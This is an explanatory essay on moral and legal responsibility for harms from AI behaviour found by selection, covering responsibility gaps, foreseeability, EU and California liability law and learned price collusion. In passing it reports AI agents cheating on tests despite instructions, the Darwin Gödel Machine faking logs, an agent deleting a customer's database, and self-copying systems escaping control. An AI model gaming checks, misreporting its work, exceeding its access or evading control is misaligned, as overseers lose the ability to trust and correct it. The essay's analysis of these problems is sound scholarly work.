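- whether it can create new copies or instances of itself;
- whether its memories, prompts, tools or code persist in later versions;
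- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting its own instructions or merging with another model;
- whether something selects among the variants, such as rewards, market success or the ability to evade detection;
- whether it can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or similar means.

Rana and Singh propose that developers of powerful agents keep lineage records, which trace each version's prompts, memories, tools and modifications back to earlier versions. They would also set conditions for release. For example, an agent couldn't rent cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and its developer would have to be able to revoke any variant.

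The checklist is more useful than a general warning, but it doesn't quite cover the point on which Boudry and his critics disagree. The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably has all five properties, since it creates new agents, passes on their code, changes it, selects among the results and lets agents run commands. Yet its researchers chose the tests and could stop the experiment at any time. An auditor would also need to ask who can stop the copying, and whether they could still do so after the system had run for a month.

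### Whose purposes, and who answers for them

According to Boudry, harm from domesticated AI comes from human intentions. If a company breeds a chatbot to be addictive, the addictiveness serves the company's purposes, just as it did when tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes. He thinks calling such a chatbot "selfish" is misleading because it draws attention away from the people who wanted it to be addictive. This is a good reason to be careful with evolutionary language, which a company could use to avoid blame for its product.

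People can control breeding without intending its results. Nobody who bred bulldogs wanted them to struggle to breathe. When many people do the selecting, the results can differ even more from what they intended. Suppose thousands of people share versions of a companion chatbot, and each keeps whichever version is most enjoyable to talk to. After enough rounds, the popular versions might discourage people from seeing their friends, because users with nobody else to talk to come back more often, even though no user was selecting for isolation. No single user could have prevented this, but the operator of the website where they shared the versions might have.

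In an ecosystem scenario, a harmful trait exists because it helped the system spread, and it need not serve any human purpose, even indirectly. Nobody could intend the harm as a means to an end, as an insurer could by knowingly adopting a discriminatory price. Describing the programs as "selfish" would therefore explain something that describing human intentions couldn't.

Somebody could still be responsible for an AI system that went feral and no longer served anyone's purposes. The rabbits that overran Australia and stripped its pastures weren't serving anyone's purposes either, but a landowner named Thomas Austin had released some on his estate in 1859 so that he could shoot them. Similarly, somebody would have released the AI system, built it with the ability to copy itself or failed to secure the computer it was on. The ethical questions would then be about that earlier decision and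 what the person could reasonably have expected, rather than about the trait that was selected.

The connection between designers and a system's behaviour weakens with each generation. Eiben and colleagues say it isn't clear how far designers are responsible for what an evolving system does several generations later. They borrow a standard from other philosophers, under which people have meaningful control only if the system's behaviour follows human interests and at least one person understands both how the process works and why it matters morally. They say nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second condition. While people still do the copying, lineage records would help to identify who made each change, but a system that had escaped would be unlikely to keep them up to date.

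## Can anyone be blamed for a strategy nobody foresaw?

Designers lose influence over a system as a search goes on, so eventually nobody may deserve blame for what it does. The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's 2004 article *The responsibility gap* in *Ethics and Information Technology*. The article starts from the way people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that. Users take on responsibility only for what they could expect from the instructions, written or unwritten.

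Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that experiments with different ways of walking. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, and then it runs into a small child. The maker never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. As a series of numbered steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
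2. Some machines change the rules they act on while they are in use.
3. Neither the makers nor the operators of these machines can fully predict or control what the machines will do.
4. For a growing class of harms, therefore, nobody had enough control to be responsible.
5. Society can't realistically give these machines up, because simpler programs can't do the same work.
6. Society must therefore either blame people unfairly or find a new way to deal with the gap.

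Matthias lists genetic algorithms among the causes, along with neural networks, reinforcement learning and software agents. He thinks designers lose the most control in genetic programming, where the search writes a whole program. The designer of a neural network still chooses its structure, and the designer of a simpler genetic algorithm still decides what each symbol in a candidate means, but he says genetic programming removes even that control.

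This leaves out the objective. A designer who never reads the winning program still decides what a program must do to win. In one of the article's own examples, a search for a route through a maze, somebody chose the rule that removes candidates that hit the walls too often. In the case of the dog, somebody decided to count battery life and, apparently, not to count running into people.

The second step is also less true of some systems today. A typical chatbot's parameters stay the same between updates, so its maker can test the finished model before release. Testing helps less with agents, which can devise a new strategy for each task without learning anything.

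### Weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could pick the wrong targets. The commanding officer didn't choose this target, and punishing the aircraft would make no sense. Sparrow thinks that fighting a war justly requires someone who can answer for the deaths, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons. Matthias, by contrast, treats the machines he discusses as indispensable.

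Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that an officer with enough training and knowledge can deserve blame for knowingly using an unpredictable weapon that then unlawfully kills civilians. The officer didn't choose the target, but knew the weapon might select a wrong one. This argument is good if the officer understood the weapon, but less convincing for a badly trained junior officer whose superiors insisted on using it. In that case, the superiors are the more obvious people to blame.

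### Four different gaps

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, people use "responsibility gap" for at least four problems. In a culpability gap, the kind that worried Matthias, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor can't tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from their government. Some US states, for example, used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors couldn't or wouldn't explain its mistakes. In an active responsibility gap, which arises before any harm occurs, the people who build or use a system don't think preventing harm is their job, or they lack the skill or motivation to do it.

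One of these gaps can exist without the others. If Sony's engineers could show that the galloping gait spread because it saved power, the injured child's parents would have an explanation even if nobody was at fault. A company could also be plainly at fault and refuse to explain anything. Large organisations can produce a gap even without a machine that learns, by spreading a decision among so many people that no single person's part seems blameworthy.

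The obvious objection is that identifying three more gaps doesn't close the one Matthias found. Parents whose child has been injured may still want to know who is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable, but it is hard to say which ones.

Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed treating robots the same way, provided that their makers reduce failures as far as technology allows and minimise the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what reasonable precautions for AI are, and they worry that engineers would end up setting the standard for judging their own work. Courts dealing with medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions, partly because professional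 opinion can be biased or too conservative.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), claims that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, which means that other people can reasonably ask someone to justify what they did. People can be answerable for a harm without being at fault, as long as they caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

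His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who takes every care but kills a child through bad luck. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if all he can say is that he did his best and it wasn't enough. Kiener thinks this is because reasons don't disappear when people fail to act on them. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but didn't should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

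With AI, many people can be in the driver's position. Kiener describes a self-driving car that skids in fog. An engineer, Carol, wrote software that speeds the car up when it detects a clear road, and a brief gap in the fog wrongly triggers it. The owner, Dan, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. The software and the tyres together caused the crash, though neither would have caused it alone. Carol and Dan both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both are answerable. Adding more contributors doesn't excuse anyone, although people who contributed less may have a weaker duty to explain themselves. But an engineer whose faulty backup system never switched on isn't answerable for the crash, because the backup didn't cause it.

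Kiener acknowledges that this abundance creates a problem. Nobody has time to question everyone who worked on a large AI system, and questioning only a few would be arbitrary and unfair.

Critics can also object that answering for a harm isn't the same as deserving blame for it, so the gap remains. Kiener replies that a gap exists only if something necessary is missing, and challenges critics to explain why anyone would need blame once everybody answers honestly. He adds that blame is still appropriate when the answers reveal a fault. One response is that the prospect of blame affects how people act beforehand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect people who can escape blame to take less care, and a company might skip safety tests because sincere apologies cost less.

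It is also unclear how to describe the "type" of harm. If the type is "injuries from the robot dog", most people who worked on the dog had a duty to guard against it. If it is "injuries from galloping", perhaps nobody did. Kiener says these duties concern specific types of harm, not harm in general, but a search can produce harms that people had never thought of as a type.

### The machine as a delegate

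Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, separates what a system does from the harm that follows, because people may foresee one without the other. That gives four kinds of case:

| | People foresaw the harm | People didn't foresee the harm |
|---|---|---|
| People foresaw the behaviour | A weapon destroys what its makers built it to destroy | A homework assistant gives detailed answers, as intended, and traumatises a teenager with an account of Nazi medical experiments |
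| People didn't foresee the behaviour | Hard to illustrate | A lifting robot reacts to an unusual request and a noisy lawnmower by wrenching a care home resident's shoulders |

Porter finds it hard to imagine surprising behaviour that causes a foreseen harm, unless "foreseen" covers harms of a general type. Much selected behaviour fits this exception. Engineers may not be surprised that a search found a trick, even if the particular trick surprises them.

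For harms that nobody foresaw, Porter relies on the idea of delegation, comparing a person who hands a task to a machine with someone who appoints a representative. The person starts the task, puts the machine in their own place and authorises it to act. What the machine causes is then attributable to that person as if they had acted themselves, even if they could neither foresee nor control it. The same goes for the developers who set the machine's limits and the regulators who approve it. All of them are open to moral judgement, but this alone doesn't mean they deserve blame. They deserve it if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the machine didn't justify the risk to other people.

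One problem is that authorisation has limits. If a man asks his accountant to reduce his tax bill, he hasn't authorised forgery, and if she forges a receipt without his knowledge, most people would blame her and not him. A search might find the equivalent of forgery, but there would be no accountant to blame. A defender of Porter could reply that the accountant already knows forgery is out of bounds, while a search has only the limits its designers give it. If they don't rule out forgery, they can't complain that the search exceeded its instructions. Even so, whether they deserve blame seems to depend on whether they should have thought of it.

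### Blaming an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he still deserves blame because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for the idea that someone who lacks control or knowledge at the time of a harm can deserve blame because of an earlier choice that led to it.

When behaviour is selected, the earlier choice is to run the search with a particular objective and safeguards, or to release what it found. Although nobody could have stopped the robot dog in mid-gallop, whoever let it experiment with its walk near children can be to blame for the injury if it was careless to do so.

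Tracing works only if the earlier choice was a mistake the person could have recognised. A sober driver who has a seizure without warning made no such choice. The drinker knew that drunk drivers crash, though he couldn't have known when he would crash or whom he would hit. If he had instead taken a new medicine with no known effect on driving, his earlier choice would look innocent. Tracing therefore only moves the knowledge condition to an earlier time, when a designer knows less about what the search will find.

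### Foreseeing a kind of harm

A drunk driver can foresee the kind of thing that might happen without foreseeing the particular crash, and that seems to be enough for blame. A designer can likewise foresee the kind of strategy that selection might produce without foreseeing the particular one.

Suppose an insurer runs 200 searches a year for profitable pricing rules, and one search in 50 selects a rule that treats some customers unfairly. The chance that at least one of the year's rules is unfair is:

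1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

Now suppose there are 1,000 possible unfair rules, all equally likely. Each has only about a 0.4% chance of winning during the year. The insurer can be 98% sure of getting an unfair rule and still be surprised by whichever one it gets.

Matthias considers a similar idea in a footnote and rejects it. A manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but he says this doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. In another footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without warning buyers of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", though it is arguably the main one for selected behaviour. Someone who throws bricks off a roof into a crowded street is to blame if they hit somebody, even though they couldn't know whether they would hit anyone, or whom. Porter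 similarly counts a harm as foreseen if it falls within an error rate that the developers knew about and accepted.

If knowing vaguely that something might go wrong were enough for blame, people would be to blame for nearly every accident, because everyone who acts knows that much. Every car maker, for example, knows that some of its cars will kill people.

One reasonable limit on blame is that designers must have known enough about the kind of failure to guard against it. If they know that candidates may tamper with their own scores, they can keep the scoring code where candidates can't reach it, but if they know only that something may go wrong, the only precaution is to give up the project. The failure should also be likely or serious enough to justify the effort of preventing it.

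The robot dog's makers would probably fail this test. They only needed to realise that a search for efficient movement might produce dangerously fast movement, and then limit the dog's speed, which they could have done without foreseeing galloping. The limit would also have worked if the dog had learned to bound or skid. Not having foreseen a particular strategy is a poor excuse when a precaution works against every strategy of that kind.

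### Designers in 2004 and 2026

How much a designer can foresee depends on what others have already found out. By 2004, Karl Sims and Robert Feldt had both seen searches game their objectives, but the collection of anecdotes didn't appear until 2018. The errors Matthias discusses reflect this, as they are mostly the mistakes of a machine that is still learning, such as a lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. He doesn't discuss machines that score extremely well by defeating the purpose of the score.

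An engineer in 2004 could therefore say, fairly plausibly, that a search that gamed its objective came as a complete surprise. (This excuse wouldn't have helped the makers of the robot dog much, since people already knew that fast, heavy objects can hurt children.)

By 2026, the excuse had become very weak for a professional. OpenAI's boat had driven in circles for points, METR had measured how often several models cheat, and Google was warning its customers about reward hacking. A company that trains AI systems and has never heard of the problem is at fault for its ignorance, like John, who pressed the treadmill button without reading the sign above it.

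The knowledge condition is not repaired for everyone, though. The Melbourne man who asked his assistant to move him up a waiting list may have had less reason to expect trouble than a developer would, although he runs an AI company. Some kinds of failure are also still poorly understood, such as the wider misbehaviour that can follow from training on seemingly harmless shortcuts. And because loopholes look obvious in hindsight, it's fairer to ask what warnings existed when the designers made their choice than whether the trick seems obvious now. (Courts have their own tests of what a defendant should have foreseen.)

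Control has improved much less. Knowing that systems cheat isn't enough to stop them, since o3 and some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cheated despite instructions not to. Designers do choose whether to run a search, what it rewards, what the candidates can access and what to release. They could have made each of these choices differently, which is what the control condition requires on the usual reading. These choices let them control how much risk they take, but not which strategy wins.

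It therefore makes more sense to blame people for taking the risk than for the particular harm that resulted. Suppose two insurers run identical searches without any safeguards. One search finds an unfair rule, while the other happens to find a fair one. The insurers were equally careless, but only one has wronged its customers. Philosophers call this moral luck, and they disagree about whether the unlucky insurer deserves more blame. Kiener's idea of answerability helps here, because the unlucky insurer owes its customers an explanation that the other doesn't, even if the two deserve the same blame.

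A designer might also take every precaution the evidence supports and still end up with a harmful strategy. Nobody would be to blame then, so a responsibility gap would remain. But it would be much narrower than the one in Matthias's argument, and no stranger than the one left by the careful lorry driver.

### Dividing responsibility among contributors

So far "the designer" has meant a whole company, but the engineer who understands a risk may have no power to stop the search. Many people also contribute to a modern AI system without meeting each other, and any of them can do their job properly and still contribute to a harm. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, warn against assuming that anyone with a role in a harm must be to blame for it. They criticise a UNESCO recommendation that responsibility for AI decisions should "always" correspond to people's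 roles.

Roles still matter because they determine what each person should have guarded against. Porter and colleagues think it's fair to give someone a duty only if it is clear, suits the situation, isn't impossibly demanding and doesn't conflict with their other duties. It would be unfair, for instance, to expect someone to take over a self-driving car safely in under ten seconds, or to tell an engineer to make a product safe by an impossible deadline.

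For a system that a company trains by selection, a reasonable division might look like this:

| Contributor | What they control | What they can usually foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever sets the objective | What earns a score and what the score leaves out | Strategies that exploit whatever is missing |
| Whoever builds the training tasks | Whether honest attempts can succeed and whether cheats can pass | Cheating on tasks that are impossible or badly checked |
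| Whoever trains the system | How long the search runs and whether to stop it | Sudden improvements that come from a trick |
| Whoever tests it | Which dangers to look for and whom to tell | Dangers that the tests would miss |
| Whoever deploys it | What the system can reach and whom it can affect | Harm to people who were absent from the tests |

These people can still cause harm for which none of them is clearly responsible. Suppose the task builder knows that some checkers accept broken code, the trainer notices a sudden jump in scores, a tester sees the model delete a file, and the deployment team knows that customers will connect the model to their databases. The model then deletes a customer's database. None of them foresaw this, although together they knew enough to expect it.

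The company, rather than the search, created this gap by failing to make sure that people shared what they knew. Managers who could have arranged this but didn't bother are to blame, and anybody who noticed something alarming and kept quiet may be too. This is another example of the active responsibility gap, and better software wouldn't close it.

People often respond to such confusion by blaming whoever was nearest. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues agree that the safety driver was negligent, but point out that she alone was held liable. Prosecutors said Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. Focusing on the driver made it easier to overlook earlier problems, including Uber's poor safety culture and its failure to build enough protection into the car. The same temptation exists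 on a larger scale in cases such as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

A company could reduce the confusion by naming someone in advance. Kiener argues that suitably placed people can take responsibility for an AI system's harms just by declaring that they do. He thinks this also makes it less arbitrary to single out one person when many are answerable. To be fair to that person and not just make them a scapegoat, the company would have to tell them what the testers had found and give them the power to stop the search.

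### Meaningful human control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed an account of "meaningful human control", which tries to prevent responsibility gaps instead of filling them afterwards. It has two conditions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that "tracking" requires the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations to respond to the relevant human reasons. "Tracing" requires that, for anything important the system does, at least one person involved in designing or using it understands what it can and can't do, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible. Unlike tracing a crash back to a drink, this is a requirement for designers to meet before anything goes wrong.

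A self-driving car might meet both conditions for control without human supervision if it stays in its own lane, with readable signs and predictable traffic. Because they don't limit control to steering and braking, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci look beyond the safety driver in the Uber crash and ask whose plans the car was serving. Uber wanted to test unfinished technology on public roads, and Arizona's authorities allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore think both share some of the moral blame and owe the public an explanation.

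Selection can easily break the tracking condition. A robot that sweeps dirt under a rug responds to its score, not to anyone's wish for a clean office. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves doubt that a system can meet the condition if it can reprogram itself in ways that may not follow its designers' reasons. It is also unclear whose reasons are relevant. A search that finds a profitable but discriminatory price responds very well to a manager's wish for profit. The condition rules this out only if the customers' interests also count, and that requires a separate moral argument.

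Tracing is the harder of the two conditions to meet for evolving systems, and Eiben and colleagues admit that nobody can yet meet it for robots that reproduce. The difference between a kind and an instance helps a little, because tracing requires enough knowledge of what a system can and can't do, which needn't mean predicting every descendant. An engineer might understand which weaknesses the search tends to exploit, how quickly a new trait could spread and how to stop it.

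But what an engineer learned about the first generation may no longer be true of the fiftieth, so someone would have to re-examine the system at intervals and halt the search when they could no longer keep up. If nobody can meet the tracing condition, that is a reason not to release the system, and a company that knows this and releases it anyway may deserve blame for that choice. This is close to Sparrow's conclusion about weapons, but the objection applies only until somebody understands the system well enough.

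A critic could object that such a strict rule would forbid many useful things. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The answer presumably depends on what counts as "sufficient" knowledge, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci leave the details to future work.

### Credit for good discoveries

If a designer can't be blamed for a bad strategy because the search found it, it seems to follow that the designer can't take credit for a good one. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation can create "achievement gaps", which mirror responsibility gaps. An achievement normally requires people to bring about something valuable through their own skill and effort. As machines do more of the work, people may get equally good or better results but have less reason to be proud of them.

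The distinction between foreseeing a kind of behaviour and foreseeing an instance of it applies to praise as well as blame. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, partly with moves that, as Porter notes, human players had never seen. Its developers expected strong play without knowing what it would look like. They could hardly claim those moves as their own, since none of them could have beaten Lee, but they deserve a great deal of credit for building a program that could find them.

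Praise and blame aren't perfectly symmetrical, though. Suppose an insurer cares only about profit, and the most profitable rule its search finds happens to be fairer than the old one. Nobody would praise the insurer for its fairness. If the rule had been unfair, many people would blame the insurer for not checking. Carelessness can be enough for blame because people owe each other a certain amount of care. Praise usually requires that someone tried to do good, or at least took more trouble than they had to. Porter and colleagues, who regret that discussions of AI concentrate on blame, suggest that people earn praise by meeting or exceeding the standard others expect of them.

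A company therefore can't escape blame for a harmful strategy by pointing out that nobody praised it for a lucky one. Nor can it consistently take credit for a new drug because it designed the search, then disown a harmful result from the same search. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine were more consistent, taking credit for its higher test scores and also publishing the system's faked logs.

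## What does the law do when a system finds a harmful strategy by itself?

A company may have to pay for damage caused by a strategy its system found, even if the company disowns that strategy. Whether it does depends less on moral blame than on what the injured person has to prove. They must show that the company was careless in a negligence claim, but not under the rules on dangerous animals and defective products. If the harm is a high price, they usually have to show that several companies made an agreement, which is especially hard when software set the prices.

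### A lamp that exploded

To win a negligence claim, a person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused damage of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the last requirement in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963).

One evening in November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh took a tea break and left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, came to play. A lamp fell into the hole and broke, and its flame ignited the paraffin vapour, causing an explosion. The eight-year-old fell in and was badly burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected his claim for that reason.

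The House of Lords allowed the appeal. The boy's injuries were mainly burns, which anyone would expect if children play with paraffin lamps. Lord Reid described the lamp as "a known source of danger" that "behaved in an unpredictable way", and he thought the unpredictability was no defence. Lord Jenkins pointed out that it would be odd if a boy could win his case after setting his clothes alight with the lamp, but not after the lamp exploded in his face.

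This is close to the moral view that foreseeing a kind of failure can be enough for blame, and it would also cover the robot dog that learned to gallop.

The rule's reach depends on how a court describes the kind of harm. In *Hughes*, the boy lost while judges treated the harm as an explosion, but he won in the House of Lords, which treated it as burns. Suppose a developer expects its coding agent to cheat on tests, and the agent instead deletes a stranger's files. The developer foresaw "misbehaviour" but perhaps not "lost files". Because the House of Lords paid more attention to the injury than to how it came about, a court that followed it would probably ask whether a reasonable developer would expect an agent that can run commands to lose somebody's files, and the answer is very likely yes.

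Proving carelessness is often the harder part of the claim. Lord Reid discussed an earlier case in which a man carrying a tea urn let it slip and scalded several children. The manageress of the tearoom had no reason to expect danger, so her employer wasn't liable. A child injured by a robot whose makers had taken every reasonable precaution would be in the same position as those children. Even if the makers had been careless, most of the evidence would be in their training records, which the family might never see or understand.

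### Elephants and dogs

Long before computers existed, courts dealt with harm caused by animals, whose behaviour nobody had designed. In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* classes a species as dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe.

The Act's section on *Strict liability for damage done by animals* makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for the damage it does, with some exceptions, however careful the keeper was. This holds even if the damage isn't of the kind that makes the species dangerous. A textbook chapter from Oxford University Press gives the example of damage done by an elephant that stumbles, though clumsiness isn't why people fear elephants.

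The rule for other animals is narrower. A dog's keeper is liable without fault only if the dog was likely to cause the kind of damage it did unless restrained, or if any such damage was likely to be severe. That likelihood must be due to a characteristic that is unusual in dogs, or that dogs show only at certain times or in certain circumstances, and the keeper must have known about it.

Lawmakers could borrow either rule for AI, although no court would treat a language model as an animal. A developer that has read reports of its own model cheating is in much the same position as someone whose dog has already bitten a visitor. The elephant rule would protect victims better, because they wouldn't have to prove what the developer knew. But someone would have to decide which AI systems it covers. This would be harder than it is for elephants, which behave much alike, because further training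 can change a model considerably. The same model may also be harmless in a chat window and dangerous when it can run commands on a company's computers.

### Products that keep learning

The European Union already imposes liability without fault for defective products, and its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly extends this to software. The new directive will apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive will still cover earlier ones. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025), published in May 2026, corrected the original date of 9 December, which had left products that went on sale that day under neither directive. The new directive excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

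A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, however careful its maker was. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after the product goes on sale. A robot dog that walked when it left the factory but later learned to gallop in a family's kitchen could therefore be defective.

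Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably appeared after the product went on sale. This defence would help the maker of a learning robot, but the directive withdraws it if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or to the lack of a necessary safety update. A manufacturer that can still send updates to a product has control in this sense, so it would struggle to avoid liability by arguing that the dog learned to gallop after it was sold.

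Another defence looks more useful to companies that train systems by selection. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. Discoveries made after the sale can also count while the manufacturer still controls the product, so a company that can send updates can't safely ignore later research.

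Discovering a defect is much easier than predicting it. Perhaps nobody would have guessed that a search for efficient movement would produce galloping, but watching the dog for an afternoon could reveal it. Researchers found most of the tricks in early digital evolution by looking at what a system had done. The defence is more plausible for a failure so rare that testing before release would probably miss it. The directive doesn't mention the cost of finding a defect, so a claimant could argue that even such a rare defect was discoverable. No court has had to decide this yet, because the new rules don't apply until December.

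National governments can also exclude the defence. A country whose law already does so can keep that law if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Any country can introduce an exclusion for specific categories of product if this is proportionate and in the public interest. A company could therefore be liable for an undiscoverable defect in one member state but not for the same defect in another.

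The directive also makes cases easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. Suppose the family discovers that the dog learned to gallop but can't work out from its software whether this caused the accident. If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the family shows that the galloping is likely to have caused the accident, the court must presume that it did. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

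The directive is much less generous about what people can claim for. Only individuals have a right to compensation, and the damage must be death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or data. Property that somebody uses only for work doesn't count, and nor does data used for work. This excludes several of the harms that selected behaviour can cause:

| Harm | Could the victim claim under the directive? |
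|---|---|
| A robot dog runs into a child | Yes, if the dog was defective |
| An AI agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| An AI agent deletes a company's customer database | No, because the company isn't an individual and used the data for work |
| An assistant cancels a stranger's pilates booking | No, because a lost place in a class isn't a listed kind of damage |
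| An insurer charges a customer more because of his name | No, because the loss is purely financial |

Victims may have other claims under national law, such as a discrimination claim against the insurer. But a system that acts through bookings, prices and messages can do a lot of harm without injuring anybody or damaging property.

### The proposal that the Commission dropped

In September 2022, alongside the revision of the product rules, the Commission proposed a second directive that would have helped people whose claims depend on somebody's fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts would have presumed a causal link in some cases, unless the defendant proved otherwise, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Parliament had gone further in 2020, when it called for strict liability, meaning liability without fault, for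 operators of high-risk AI.

Discussions of the directive stopped until the EU had adopted its AI Act and made little progress afterwards. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. In May 2025 a parliamentary committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), from EAPIL, an association of specialists in cross-border law, dates the published notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025. According to Euronews (2025), one reason given by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, was that the directive would have led member states to "apply the rules in different ways".

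Without it, member states still apply their own rules on fault, which also differ. Someone harmed by a company that carelessly used an AI system it didn't make will usually have to rely on those rules, including any help they give with evidence.

### Blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses a narrower problem. It stops a company from defending itself by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so the rule applies to a business that uses an AI agent as well as to the laboratory that trained it.

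Few defendants seem to have tried this argument. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found only one case in which a defendant had tried it, in Canada, and none in which it had succeeded. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

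Lord Reid said of the tea urn that if the ceiling had fallen and upset it, the employer wouldn't have been liable merely for failing to clear the children away, because the ceiling would have caused the accident. In California, a developer can no longer rely on its agent's autonomy alone to argue that the agent's strategy was a similar outside event, which broke the causal link between the developer's own carelessness and the harm.

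The state's chamber of commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, worried that courts would go further and refuse to hear any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to say that defendants can still present other defences and evidence, including on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

The amendment was probably fair, but it preserves the best excuse for selected behaviour, which is that nobody could have foreseen what the system did. AB 316 only stops a developer from telling a Californian court that the system acted on its own. In moral terms, it limits excuses about control but leaves excuses about knowledge largely intact. It also creates no new right to compensation, so the claimant still needs to prove negligence or find some other ground.

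### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

In all these cases, the victim knows that something has gone wrong. But customers may not notice when prices are too high, and it is possible that nobody has broken the law.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, were the first to show clearly that pricing algorithms can learn collusive strategies by themselves. They simulated a market with two companies, each of which set its prices using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In every period, each algorithm chose one of 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above what a monopolist would charge. Each had access to the prices both had charged in the previous period. Nobody instructed the algorithms to collude, they couldn't communicate, and they started with no information about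 the market.

A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table with an estimate of how much profit each price will bring in each situation. Here there were 225 situations (15 × 15 possible pairs of previous prices) and 15 prices to choose from, so the table had 3,375 entries. After each period, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

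Here α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ determines how much future profit counts. At first the algorithms tried prices at random, then they gradually shifted to the ones with the highest estimates.

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues calculated a profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit of each company once the algorithms have settled, π_N is the profit under ordinary competition and π_M is the profit if the companies behaved like a single monopolist. If competition would earn each company $100 and monopoly $150, a gain of 85% means each earns $142.50. Across all the learning settings tested, the gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the main experiment it averaged 85% with two companies, 64% with three and 56% with four.

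High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. If both had been charging 1.78, the other typically cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period. Both then raised their prices again, usually within five to seven periods. Economists call this response a punishment, though neither algorithm needs a concept of punishment to produce it. In more than 95% of cases, the algorithm that cut its price first lost money overall by doing so.

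In an invented example, two shops each earn $10 a day at a high price. One cuts its price and earns $14 that day, but the other responds, and the first shop earns $6, $8 and $9 over the next three days before prices recover. It earned an extra $4 and then lost $7, but a shop that cared only about today would still cut its price. Similarly, when Calvano and colleagues made their algorithms give little weight to future profit, the profit gain fell to 16%. It was also small when the algorithms couldn't remember previous prices.

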